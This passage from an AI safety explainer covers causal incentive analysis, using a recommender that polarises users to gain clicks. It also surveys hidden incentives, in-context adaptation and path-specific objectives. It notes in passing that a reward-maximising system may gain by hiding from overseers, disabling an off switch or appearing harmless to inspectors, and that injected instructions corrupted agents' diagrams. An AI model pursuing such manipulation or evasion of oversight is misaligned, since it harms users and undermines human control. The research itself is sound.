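  later opinion ◀──────────┘
```

The post still affects the user's later opinion, but no arrow leads from that opinion to the reward. The system therefore has no instrumental control incentive on later opinion under the path test, but it has one on predicted clicks, so it would still look for posts that suit the user.

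Kenton and colleagues replied that this conclusion depends on how the platform obtained its user model, which the diagram does not show. Platforms commonly fit such models to past users' clicks. In the running example, the polarising post had already changed some of those users' opinions by the time they clicked. The fitted model therefore predicts 0.48 clicks for the balanced post and 0.70 for the polarising one, so the recommender shows everyone the polarising post, as it did when the platform rewarded real clicks.

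If polarising posts stopped changing opinions and the platform refitted the model on new records, the model would predict 0.48 and 0.45, and a recommender trained on those predictions would switch to the balanced post. The policy therefore depends on how posts change opinions, even though no path in the diagram leads through later opinion to the reward. Kenton and colleagues interpret this dependence as a sign that the system influences its users in a goal-directed way.

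The platform could instead use a model that predicts what users would click on if posts did not change their opinions. Its predictions would be 0.48 and 0.45 regardless of how posts actually affect opinions.

| What the user model predicts | Do polarising posts change opinions? | Balanced post | Polarising post | Post chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks by users whom posts have affected | Yes | 0.48 | 0.70 | Polarising |
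| Clicks by users whom posts have affected | No | 0.48 | 0.45 | Balanced |
| Clicks by unaffected users | Yes or no | 0.48 | 0.45 | Balanced |

Everitt and colleagues seem to have had in mind a model of users unaffected by earlier posts. They warned that the model must predict what the original user would click on, and suggested training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered that post individually.

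That would not be enough in the running example, because the polarising post changes users' opinions before they click on it, so it would get 0.70 clicks even if users saw nothing else. The developers would also have to record opinions and calculate the clicks for an audience that is still 10% extreme, which gives 0.45. This is a special case of a path-specific objective, which leaves out the part of an action's effect that passes through chosen variables.

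The theorem behind the path test is still correct. Once the prediction rule is fixed, changing a user's opinion has no effect on that user's predicted clicks. The mistake is to infer that the policy has nothing to do with changing opinions, when the prediction rule itself came from data about changed opinions. A mechanised causal graph includes this connection:

```
 opinion rule ──▶ prediction rule ──▶ policy
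```

An ordinary causal influence diagram cannot represent this connection, so even an analyst who ran the discovery experiments correctly would lose it by converting the results into one and looking only at the diagram.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust graphical incentive tests only when no arrow leads from another mechanism into the mechanism of a non-decision variable. An analyst can check this by asking whether each non-decision variable's mechanism would be different if some other part of the world worked differently. A reward formula that developers wrote by hand will often pass, but a reward model fitted to people's behaviour will usually fail because it depends on how people behave. Kenton and colleagues consider the condition reasonable in many settings, and they leave open whether the tests can be extended to cover dependent mechanisms.

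More recent safety work also relies on the path test. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval. The paper uses the test to prove that the agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards. But an overseer who judges actions by their likely consequences would approve different actions if those consequences changed, so the agent's policy can still adapt to long-term effects through the overseer's foresight. The method relies on this foresight by design, but "no control incentive" does not mean that the policy is independent of the future.

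### An actor and its critic

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised the other case privately in 2019. It concerns actor-critic learning, a common reinforcement learning method that splits the learner into an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. Training adjusts the critic's estimates to match the rewards that follow, and adjusts the actor to choose actions the critic rates highly.

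In a recommender built this way, the actor picks the post and the critic estimates the clicks for each post. The score in the diagram below is the critic's estimate for the post the actor picked. Following Kenton and colleagues, the actor's utility is this score, and the critic's utility is its accuracy, measured as the negative of the squared difference between the click and the score.

```
               ┌────────────────────────┐
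               │                        ▼
             post ────▶ opinion ────▶ click
               │                        │
               ▼                        ▼
estimates ──▶ score ──────────────▶ accuracy
```

No arrow leads from the estimates to the post because the critic affects the actor through training, not as an observation the actor has when it chooses. If the actor tries both posts often enough in training, the critic's best estimates are 0.48 and 0.70, and the actor learns to show the polarising post.

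Christiano pointed out that one could reasonably treat only the critic as an agent and the actor as part of its environment. The estimates would then be the only decision and accuracy the only utility. The only directed path between them runs through the score, so neither opinion nor click would have an instrumental control incentive. An analyst would conclude that the system is not trying to influence its users or their clicks. Yet the system has learned to show a post that gets 0.25 of its 0.70 clicks by changing users' opinions.

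The discovery algorithm's experiments reveal the mistake. If polarising posts stop changing opinions and the actor and critic both train again, the critic's estimates become 0.48 and 0.45 and the actor switches to the balanced post. If only the actor trains again, it keeps showing the polarising post, because it responds to the critic's estimates and not directly to what happens to users. The actor's policy therefore depends on the critic's, which makes the post a decision too. Christiano's diagram also breaks the rule that Kenton and colleagues drew from the user-model case, because it treats the post as a non-decision variable even though the post's mechanism depends on another mechanism.

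The correct detailed diagram has two agents with different utilities, but it does not show what the system has an incentive to influence. The test for instrumental control incentives covers only a single agent. If we apply it to each agent separately, it finds no incentive for either one to control opinion, because the critic affects its accuracy only through the score and the actor affects its own score directly. The two agents give the system a reason to change opinions only in combination.

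Kenton and colleagues call for a new incentive concept that captures this joint influence. Hammond and colleagues had hoped that causal games would provide a basis for one. They suggested asking, for example, whether an agent has a particular incentive in any rational outcome of the game.

For now, a coarser diagram gives a clearer answer. If we leave out the estimates, the score and accuracy, we get the original three-variable recommender, with the post as the decision and the click as the utility. This diagram also describes the system correctly, and its path from post to opinion to click shows that an incentive is possible.

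| Diagram | Decisions | Utilities | Incentive to influence opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic as the only agent | Estimates | Accuracy | None, which is misleading |
| Actor and critic as two agents | Post, estimates | Score, accuracy | Single-agent test does not apply |
| Whole system as one agent | Post | Click | Possible |

Grouping the variables also turns the click from a chance node into a utility node.

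### Choosing the variables

The actor-critic case shows that more detail can make an incentive harder to find. When developers train several parts of a system to serve one another, it helps to draw at least one diagram that treats them as a single agent. That diagram still needs to include the variable being studied. A diagram with only the post and the click would be accurate, but nobody could use it to check for an incentive to influence opinions.

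The same coarse diagram also helps with the user-model case if we leave out the user model and its predictions and include real clicks. When the platform fits the model to affected users, the policy responds both to how posts change opinions and to how opinions affect clicks. The discovery algorithm would therefore label real clicks as the utility, even though the platform never rewards them directly, and the path through opinion would reappear.

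Kenton and colleagues also advise choosing variables that matter to the analysis, either as means of influence or for their own sake, and giving each variable a set of possible values that covers every case without overlap. For instance, "moderate" and "extreme" are not enough if some users have no opinion.

Setting one variable should also never make a value of another logically impossible. If the platform shows only one post, "balanced post shown" and "polarising post shown" should not be separate nodes, because an experimenter could not set both to "yes".

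Finally, there must be a well-defined way to set each mechanism as well as each variable. This requirement would have helped with the predicted-click recommender, because an analyst has to find out where the prediction rule came from to say how one would change it.

### Policies that look like ordinary variables

A diagram can also mislead by drawing a policy as though it were an ordinary variable. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) does this in its diagram of overridden actions. It draws the policy as a decision node, so the arrow into it from the override rule looks like an information link.

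Suppose staff randomly block 40% of the polarising posts that the recommender chooses and show a blank page instead, which gets no clicks. A recommender that knew which posts staff would block could choose the polarising post whenever it would get through and the balanced post otherwise. It would average 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.612 clicks per user. Without that knowledge, it would average only 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.42 from the polarising post, so its best policy is always to choose the balanced post, which averages 0.48. An analyst who mistook the arrow for an information link would wrongly predict that the recommender switches between the two posts.

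Even with the right arrows, the diagram depends on the learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt's diagrams show the problem that an algorithm effectively solves, which may differ from the environment that produces its data. An algorithm that searches directly for the policy with the most reward would learn to choose the balanced post. Q-learning bases its estimates on the actions carried out, so its estimates would still be 0.70 for the polarising post and 0 for the blank page, and it would keep choosing the polarising post.

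Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning ends up with a policy that would be optimal if nobody modified its actions. They therefore represent Q-learning with a diagram in which actions take effect unchanged, even though the real environment modifies them.

The two diagrams admit different incentives. A system that directly maximises reward may gain by hiding from its overseers, disabling an off switch, or making its policy look harmless to anyone who inspects it. The diagram for Q-learning admits none of these incentives, although a robot trained with Q-learning would also not learn to avoid damaging itself. Langlois and Everitt could not draw a complete diagram with a single decision for one version of Sarsa, a related algorithm, because that version's objective does not correspond to a well-defined optimisation problem.

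### Can language models draw the diagrams?

Language models can already produce diagrams in the right format. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had them build CIDs by calling functions based on PyCID, and automatically checked the diagrams for loops, disconnected parts and similar faults. The researchers then gave the diagram to a language-model agent as text and told it to reason about the consequences of its actions. With GPT-4o, the agent's refusal rate on harmful tasks was 54, 16 and 13 percentage points higher on three benchmarks than under earlier safety prompts.

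Much of the gain on the first benchmark, which tests agents that operate a phone, came from updating the diagram during the task. Without updates, the refusal rate fell from 80.0% to 37.1%. In one task, the user asks the agent to follow a friend's suggestion, and the agent can learn that the friend is planning a theft only by reading the text messages.

These results show that the diagrams can help an agent act safely, but they don't show that the diagrams are correct. The automatic check covers only their structure, and two of the four models tested added incorrect nodes when an attacker planted instructions in what the agent read. The diagrams also serve a different purpose from an incentive analysis. They cannot show what training gave the agent an incentive to do, because their utility nodes include outcomes, such as a privacy violation, that the agent should take into account but that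 may have had no role in its training.

*LAMDA*, published in the journal *Decision Analysis*, describes a similar method for helping people make decisions. A language model turns a plain-language description into an influence diagram and regenerates parts that fail a check.

Models have had mixed results in tests of whether they get the arrows right. In *NoisyCausal* (2026), GPT-4 recovered causal graphs from clean text with an F1 score above 0.85, where 1 means finding every true arrow and adding no false ones. But its accuracy depended on noise in the text and the wording of the prompt. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real-world text, which is harder, and the best model averaged 0.535.

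In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open-weight models descriptions of the variables in six published graphs and asked, for each pair, whether one variable directly causes the other. The models usually drew too many arrows. They mistook 40.0% of indirect links and 36.0% of reversed links for direct ones, and in more than 80% of these errors they reported at least 80% confidence.

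In the path test, an extra arrow can only add paths, so it may suggest an incentive that doesn't exist but cannot cause a real one to be missed. A missing arrow can, and the larger models left out between 17% and 52% of the true arrows, depending on the graph. The largest models tested had 72 billion parameters and were well behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* that language models should not supply arrows at all, because it is hard to tell whether a model's arrow reflects data, common belief, the wording of the prompt or an invented explanation. They would let AI agents prepare data, explain methods and suggest assumptions, but leave causal conclusions to formal algorithms and human experts.

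Their concern is most serious for arrows about people, such as the one from post to opinion. When a language model draws an arrow based on the code that computes the reward, a person can check the arrow against that code. A language model can therefore provide a useful first draft of the diagram for a system whose design is well documented.

None of these tests covers arrows between mechanisms. Even if a language model drew the predicted-click diagram perfectly and the diagram passed every structural check, the analyst would still have to ask how the platform trained its user model.

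## Separating the training process from the policy it produces

Most machine learning systems stop learning at some point, after which the policy no longer changes. Kenton and colleagues' definition requires an agent to adapt, so they consider the training process an agent, but generally not the policy it produces.

The paper illustrates this with a thermostat. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat already on the wall will keep switching the heater on when the room gets cold, which makes the room colder. It doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known the heater would cool the room, they would probably have designed the thermostat differently. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so the combination counts as an agent. Similarly, a spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different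 world.

Now suppose polarising posts stop changing opinions after the recommender's training ends. The frozen policy keeps showing the polarising post and gets 0.45 clicks per user, although a retrained system would switch to the balanced post and get 0.48.

Retraining helps only if the new data reflect what has changed. If the platform retrains every night on its own click records, those records contain no balanced posts, because the policy never shows any. The system would still switch to balanced posts in this case if it retains the 0.48 figure for them from its first training. But if polarising posts stayed at 0.70 while balanced posts became popular enough to get 0.80, the system could not detect the change unless it sometimes showed a balanced post.

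The deployed recommender shows everyone polarising posts because training selected that behaviour when it was rewarded. An analyst who experimented only on the deployed system would find that it does not respond to their interventions, and might conclude that it has no incentive to change opinions. Kenton and colleagues therefore recommend including the creation process when looking for goal-directed behaviour, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

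### Incentives that are present but hidden

Some systems keep learning while people use them, and their outputs affect the data they learn from next. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this effect auto-induced distributional shift in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. For example, a news site that promotes inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away and change what the remaining readers want. Such shifts can be desirable, as when a collision warning leads a driver to brake and avoid the predicted crash.

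A learner can sometimes perform better by causing such a shift. To describe whether it will, Krueger and colleagues use three terms:

- An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance.
- It is revealed to a learner that would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden.
- It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

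For example, a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks has an incentive to drive away users whose clicks are hard to predict. With a myopic learner, whose training signal counts only the immediate result of each output, this incentive is hidden because the learner cannot connect the articles it shows today with who visits tomorrow. Another learner might be able to make that connection but never learn which articles drive users away, in which case the incentive would be revealed but not pursued.

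The running example needs a small change to show this. So far, the polarising post has changed opinions before the user clicks, so even a myopic learner gains from the change. Suppose instead that users click first and change their opinions afterwards, in time for their next visit. The click rates calculated earlier still apply to each visit. With the original audience, they are 0.48 for the balanced post and 0.45 for the polarising one. Once 60% of users are extreme, they are 0.38 and 0.70.

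A myopic learner that starts with the original audience will show the balanced post and get 0.48 clicks on every visit. A learner that counts future clicks will show the polarising post, lose 0.03 clicks on the first visit, and gain 0.22 on each visit after that. The incentive to polarise users exists in both cases, but the myopic learner does not detect it. If something else had already made 60% of the audience extreme, the myopic learner would also show polarising posts, because they would get more clicks straight away.

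The tests in earlier sections identify the incentives present given the diagram's utility nodes, but they don't show whether a particular learning algorithm would find them. Krueger and colleagues point out that developers often hide an incentive they can't remove. For instance, a model would score better if it memorised the answers to its final test, so developers keep the test data out of training. Hiding can work well, but it depends on details of the algorithm that a developer may later change for other reasons.

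Hiding an incentive to change users is different from giving the system an incentive to keep them as they are. Krueger and colleagues prefer hiding the incentive in many cases, because people should remain free to change their minds after hearing a good argument.

### Testing whether an algorithm reveals the incentive

Real recommenders are too complicated to answer this question, because a system may fail to pursue an incentive through lack of data, capacity or luck. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests so simple that any learner should pursue the incentive if it is revealed.

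In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of 0, and its loss is the squared error. If its predictions didn't affect the numbers, it would do best to predict 0 for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number stops the first from varying on the next step, which makes it easy to predict. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting 0 for both then gives an expected loss of 2 per step. Predicting just above 0.5 for the second adds about 0.25 to the loss but removes the error on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25. A learner fails the test if it takes advantage of this.

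The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its past self. On each step the agent cooperates or defects without observing anything, and its reward depends on this action and its previous one.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step, but it lowers the next step's reward by a full point. Steady defection therefore earns −1/2 a step, while steady cooperation earns 0. The researchers trained the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it passes the test if it defects. Cooperation, though usually welcome in a game like this, here means that supposedly myopic training has produced behaviour that increases later reward.

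Ordinary myopic learners passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At a set interval of training steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. This is a form of meta-learning, in which an outer loop adjusts learners that are learning in an inner loop. The loss and rewards stayed the same, and each learner's own updates were still myopic, but with large populations the learners often failed both tests. Short intervals also increased the failure rate, because they give the outer loop more chances to select among learners.

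One reason is that the outer loop's comparison depends on more than one step. It compares learners on the last step of each interval, and a learner that cooperated on the step before starts it a point ahead. Krueger and colleagues checked this with another outer loop, which maximised total reward over the interval. That loop also produced cooperation, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

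Population-based training, by contrast, produced cooperation even when the interval was a single step. The researchers explain this with an example of five learners that all cooperate until one starts to defect. The defector earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so the method replaces one of them with a copy of the defector. On the next step, the new copy earns 1/2 because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2 and is replaced. Under the same rules, both defectors earn −1/2 on the following step and the three cooperators earn 0, so the method copies a cooperator next. Defectors keep appearing, but they do badly once their earlier defection lowers their reward.

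### The simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on something. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the click. The more the top article interests users, the more loyal they become to the site, and seeing an article always increases their interest in that type. The researchers ran the simulation with 20 learners, each with its own copy of the site, and repeated it 20 times with and without population-based training.

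With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the audience and its interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. Some drift is inevitable in the simulation, so the important comparison is between learners with the same accuracy. Population-based training was associated with less drift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more drift above it, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly good at its task before it can exploit the shift.

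This evidence is weaker than that from the two small tests. The comparison averages over all time steps, and learners that reach high accuracy early spend more of the run at high accuracy, with more time for their audience to drift. Some of the extra drift may therefore be due to timing. The results also held only when the mix of users was roughly even at the start and changed faster than the users' interests did.

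### Which loop adapts

The two small tests show that one system can contain several processes that adapt to different things. In the dilemma, for example, if the previous action stopped affecting the reward, defecting would still earn half a point more on the current step, and there would no longer be any reason to cooperate.

| System | Behaviour in the original dilemma | Behaviour if past actions stopped mattering |
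|---|---|---|
| Myopic learner, trained alone | Defects | Defects |
| Myopic learners in a large population with an outer loop | Often cooperate | Would learn to defect |
| Cooperating policy, frozen before the change | Cooperates | Cooperates |

A mechanised graph of the second system therefore needs an arrow from the rule for future rewards to the policy, unlike a graph of the first. The frozen policy cooperates for the same reason as the second system, but it can no longer respond to a change in that rule. An analyst who looked only at the loss function, or at the update rule for a single learner, would draw the first system's graph for all three systems.

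The outer loop can be a choice made by people. Suppose a platform trains several myopic recommenders, tries each with a separate group of users for a month, and keeps the one with the most clicks in the final week. In the version of the example where opinions change between visits, the platform would keep a recommender that happened to show polarising posts from the start. By the final week, its users would click at a rate of 0.70, compared with 0.48 for the other groups. Choosing among systems this way would reveal the incentive, even though the staff never rewarded any system for future clicks.

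### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. It trains several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves them to different copies during training, for example after every step. A learner that cooperates in one copy then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. As long as there are more learners than steps between the outer loop's comparisons, no learner returns to a copy before the next comparison, so cooperating gives it no advantage over the others.

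In both small tests, context swapping lowered the failure rate to near that of ordinary learners, except in the dilemma when the population and the interval were both small. With ten learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues present swapping as a remedy. We can also read it, though they do not, as an approximate mechanism intervention, meaning a change to how the world works that the training process can adapt to. Here, the mechanism is the rule by which a learner's action affects the same learner's later rewards. If swapping stops the learners from cooperating, their earlier cooperation depended on that rule.

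The intervention is only approximate because past actions still have an effect. A learner's reward still depends on the previous action in its current copy, even though another learner took that action. If the learners behave alike, the previous learner probably did what the new one would have done, so cooperators still tend to land in copies where someone has just cooperated. Population-based training makes learners more alike by copying them, which might help to explain the exception.

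Context swapping failed in the simulated recommender. It made no significant difference to how fast or how far the audience drifted under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies of the site start with identical users but soon diverge, so the best recommendations differ between copies.

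The swap separated learners from the later effects of their recommendations, but it also kept giving them new audiences to predict, so the unchanged drift doesn't show that the learners had no incentive to cause it. A real platform that rotated its recommenders among cities or countries would have this problem from the start. Swapping also wouldn't help in the original running example, where the post changes the user's opinion before the click, because the learner benefits from that change before it moves on.

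### A myopic learner that cooperates anyway

The hardest case for this analysis has no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran the dilemma with Q-learning, which acts on each action's estimated reward, and gave future rewards no weight. The learner chose at random 10% of the time, so it took its lower-rated action on about 5% of steps. It should have learned to defect, but in three of five runs it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

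The cause is a correlation in the learner's history. In periods when it mostly cooperates, its previous action was usually to cooperate, whatever it does now, and the same holds for defecting. We can work out the average rewards in each kind of period from the reward table.

| Period | Average reward for cooperating | Average reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates on 95% of steps | −0.05 | 0.45 |
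| Learner defects on 95% of steps | −0.95 | −0.45 |

Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in both good and bad periods, but the learner keeps only one average reward for each action across its whole history. Most of its cooperation happens in good periods, and much of its defection happens in bad ones. If about 94% of all steps fall in periods of cooperation, both averages are about −0.05, so defecting no longer looks better to the learner.

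The learner can stay near this balance. If the estimate for defecting rises above the one for cooperating, the learner starts to defect, soon earns −1/2 per step, and the estimate for defecting falls again. Krueger and colleagues found that in the runs that kept cooperating, the two estimates stayed close together, at around −0.07. In the other runs, the estimates settled at about −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting, close to the values in the bottom row of the table.

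The distinction between observing and intervening, which came up with users' opinions, also applies here. Having cooperated is evidence that the learner was in a good period, but the learner mistakenly treats the good period as an effect of cooperating.

The result is fragile. In a larger set of 30 runs, which included the first five, only ten learners kept cooperating. All 30 runs began with an invented memory of defecting after defecting and with the previous action set to cooperate. Without such a start, the learner always ended up defecting. But where cooperation took hold, it lasted in much longer runs of 50,000 steps. Context swapping prevented cooperation every time, as we would expect if the cause is a link between the learner's present reward and its own past actions.

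A test that assumes optimal policies cannot detect this behaviour. If the utility is the current reward, the only optimal policy is to defect, however past actions affect rewards. In the diagram, the learner therefore has no incentive to influence its next reward, and an analyst would predict steady defection. That prediction is wrong in these runs because the learner acts suboptimally by cooperating, which lowers its current reward by half a point per step.

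Kenton and colleagues' discovery method also assumes that agents respond optimally, but someone who ran its experiments on the real learner could still find that the learner's policy depends on how its actions affect later rewards. If past actions stopped affecting rewards, the difference between good and bad periods would disappear and the learner would soon defect. The experimenter would have to repeat the training many times, with the right starting conditions, because they could easily miss this dependence in a single run.

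### Models that adapt without retraining

Kenton and colleagues qualify their claim about frozen policies with "in general", and language models are a major exception. A language model's weights stay fixed during use, but each reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation. If a user tells the model that a file has moved, it can look in the new place without any retraining.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, treat adaptation as a matter of degree, using a scale from the philosopher Daniel Dennett on which systems adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning or by learning from others. They place language models at the top because people can teach them things in a prompt. They also suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts and how well it does afterwards, for example by its regret, the gap between its result and the best result available.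 When polarising posts stop working, the frozen recommender's regret is 0.48 − 0.45 = 0.03 clicks per user, and stays there until someone retrains it. No policy could avoid the much larger fall from 0.70 to 0.48, so that fall is not a failure to adapt.

Whether a language model's policy changes during a conversation depends on what we count as one round. Suppose the model picks a series of posts for one user and sees every click. If the whole series is one round, the policy is the fixed rule that turns the history so far into the next post, and the model observes that polarising posts have stopped working through an information link. If each post is a separate round, the rule for choosing posts changes in response to how the world works, which is what Kenton and colleagues require of an agent. A developer who wants to know what the model adapts to then has to experiment on the trained model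 as well as on its training.

One such experiment changes the reward. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave language models a numerical reward after each attempt at a task, then showed them all their earlier attempts and rewards before the next attempt. The answers improved as this record grew, even when the model itself had produced the rewards. The researchers concluded that language models can do reinforcement learning in a conversation, without any change to their weights.

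If language models learn from rewards in context, they should do worse when the rewards are wrong. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, using programming problems and a simulated science laboratory. They kept the attempts but reversed the rewards, replaced them with random ones or removed them. Each time, the models improved almost as much as they did with the true rewards. In a further test with six models, true rewards produced more improvement than false ones in only 14 of 360 cases.

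Kwon and colleagues found that the models mostly imitated what they saw. When shown earlier attempts without any rewards, a model repeated one of them in 34.3% of its answers, compared with 16.3% when it saw none. Adding the rewards helped only slightly. When the researchers marked every attempt as a failure, the model still repeated one in about 27% of its answers.

By Kenton and colleagues' standard, this is at most weak adaptation to the reward, since changing the reward rule barely changes the behaviour. The result also shows that improvement over a conversation is poor evidence of what a model is adapting to. But Kwon and colleagues tested only small and mid-range models, and the largest models may use rewards better. They also excluded agents that write down lessons from their attempts.

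Models respond more clearly to changes in their surroundings. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took computer tasks that an agent could already solve and changed something its solution relied on, such as write access to a folder. The goal stayed the same and each task was still solvable. On one set of tasks, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, and the average for seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. A policy that could not adapt would have failed nearly all the changed tasks, because the researchers kept only changes that broke the original solution.

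Singh and colleagues also described the change in the instructions, to find out how much of the fall came from not knowing about it. This recovered about 72% of the lost performance on average. But even without being told, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something was different in about 80% of their attempts. GPT-5.5 then revised its approach in 77.5% of attempts, while Grok-4.20 did so in only 47.1% and more often repeated what had already failed.

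*AdaExploreBench*, the test in which hidden rules change without warning, is closer to the recommender's situation. Six of the eight models did better than chance before the change, and they lost 26.9 percentage points on average immediately after it. None fully recovered. The models were better at detecting that a new factor mattered than at detecting that a familiar factor now had the opposite effect. They detected only the first kind of change in 17.7% of episodes and only the second in 4.1%. This is a problem for incentive analysis, where the key experiment is to change the effect of something familiar, such as how a post affects opinions.

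Some agents also keep a record of their experience from one task to the next, which adds another loop between the conversation and the training process. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tested 20 models in 18 environments that changed partway through a series of tasks. Scores fell by about 36 points between the last task before a change and the first task it affected. The two tasks differed, so not all of this fall was a failure to adapt.

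None of these experiments tested whether a model learns during a conversation that it can gain by changing its user's opinions. They do show that training with short-sighted rewards does not rule this out, because the trained model can adapt to what happens after training. A developer could test for it by running the same conversations with two groups of simulated users, one whose opinions respond to what the model says and one whose opinions don't, and checking whether the model comes to treat the two groups differently.

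How much a model adapts after training also depends on the training itself. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary computer tasks, and its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on unchanged tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on changed ones. When half of the training tasks contained such changes, the model reached 27.6% on new changed tasks and did about as well as before on unchanged ones. A training process can thus produce a policy that does some of the adapting itself, and developers who train agents to cope with unexpected changes are deliberately working toward such policies.

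## Changing the objective to remove the incentive

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a training objective under which a recommender gains nothing by changing its users' opinions in any direction. A more obvious way to stop it from polarising users is to penalise extreme opinions, but the platform would then have to decide which opinions count as extreme and how bad each one is, and the system would have an incentive to push users towards the opinions the platform prefers.

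### Delicate and stable states

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call delicate states. A state is delicate if a correct reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily cause harm. A person's political beliefs may be delicate, because there may be no ethical way to rank them. In other cases a ranking exists but designers can't use it. For example, the law may forbid a trading system from deliberately moving a market price, or a system may be able to rewrite its own reward function and remove the penalty for rewriting it.

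Removing the incentive to influence a delicate state makes a system safe only if the state is stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing it is unlikely to cause harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives use as a mallet. Similarly, a program that makes users type a command before it deletes their files protects them from accidents but not from an attacker. One example of harm is enough to show that a state is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that a state is stable.

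### Scoring posts as if opinions had followed a baseline

The method has three steps:

1. Choose a baseline, such as a default action.
2. Estimate how the delicate state would have evolved under the baseline.
3. Score each action by the utility it would get if the delicate state had evolved that way and everything else had responded to the action as usual.

If Z is the delicate state and ā the default action, the score of action a is

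$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\right],$$

the expected utility when the system takes action a but Z has the value it would have had under ā. If more decisions follow, the calculation also needs a policy for them, and Farquhar and colleagues use the one the system currently expects to follow. This objective is path-specific because it counts only the effects of an action that reach the utility without passing through Z.

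If the recommender's default is the balanced post, which leaves 10% of users with extreme opinions, the balanced post scores 0.48 and the polarising post 0.45. The system therefore switches to the balanced post, and actual clicks fall from 0.70 to 0.48 per user.

```
 post ─────────────────────▶ score
                               ▲
 opinion under baseline ───────┘
```

The diagram shows the problem that training now solves. It has no path from the post through opinion to the score, so there is no instrumental control incentive on opinion. On the real platform, posts still change opinions and opinions still affect clicks, so an analyst who applied the path test to a diagram of the platform would find a possible incentive that this system doesn't have. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that we have to read a system's incentives from the diagram of the problem that training makes it optimal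 for.

The estimate of the delicate state must not depend on the action being scored, even indirectly. If the platform surveyed users after each post and used their answers as the "baseline" opinions for that same post, the score would again depend on the post's effect on users' opinions.

### Choosing the baseline

Farquhar and colleagues describe three kinds of baseline. They consider a policy baseline the most principled. For this baseline, the designers pick a policy they trust and simulate how the delicate state would evolve under it, which requires a good model of the whole system. A state baseline uses a rule for how the state tends to change by itself. The simplest baseline holds the state fixed at its present value, which is reasonable if the designers can measure the state and expect it to change little.

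The choice can determine which post the system shows. In the table below, the 20% for natural drift is assumed, and the random policy shows each post to half of the users.

| Baseline | Extreme users assumed | Score of balanced post | Score of polarising post | Post chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions fixed at the start | 10% | 0.48 | 0.45 | Balanced |
| Always show the balanced post | 10% | 0.48 | 0.45 | Balanced |
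| Opinions drift naturally | 20% | 0.46 | 0.50 | Polarising |
| Show a random post | 35% | 0.43 | 0.575 | Polarising |

The polarising post scores higher whenever more than one in seven users are extreme under the baseline. The system has no incentive to change opinions in any row, but in the last two it shows everyone the polarising post because that post suits the assumed audience. The real share of extreme users then rises to 60%.

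Holding opinions fixed gives the safest result here, but it can cause lock-in. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* uses this term for a problem with systems that judge everything by a person's initial preferences. If a user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, a therapy chatbot of this kind may keep encouraging them, even though the user would later have questioned them.

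A system that judges outcomes by a user's initial preferences can also end up changing them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An assistant that maximises his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. This changes his preferences as a side effect and leaves him unhappy.

A baseline in which preferences evolve as they would without the system avoids some lock-in. But it rules out helping people improve on that natural course, and it leads to the same result for the reluctant poet.

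### What experiments cannot tell the designers

The scores for the three-variable recommender are easy to estimate. In this model, the platform needs only the opinions after a balanced post and the click rate for each combination of post and opinion, and it can measure both.

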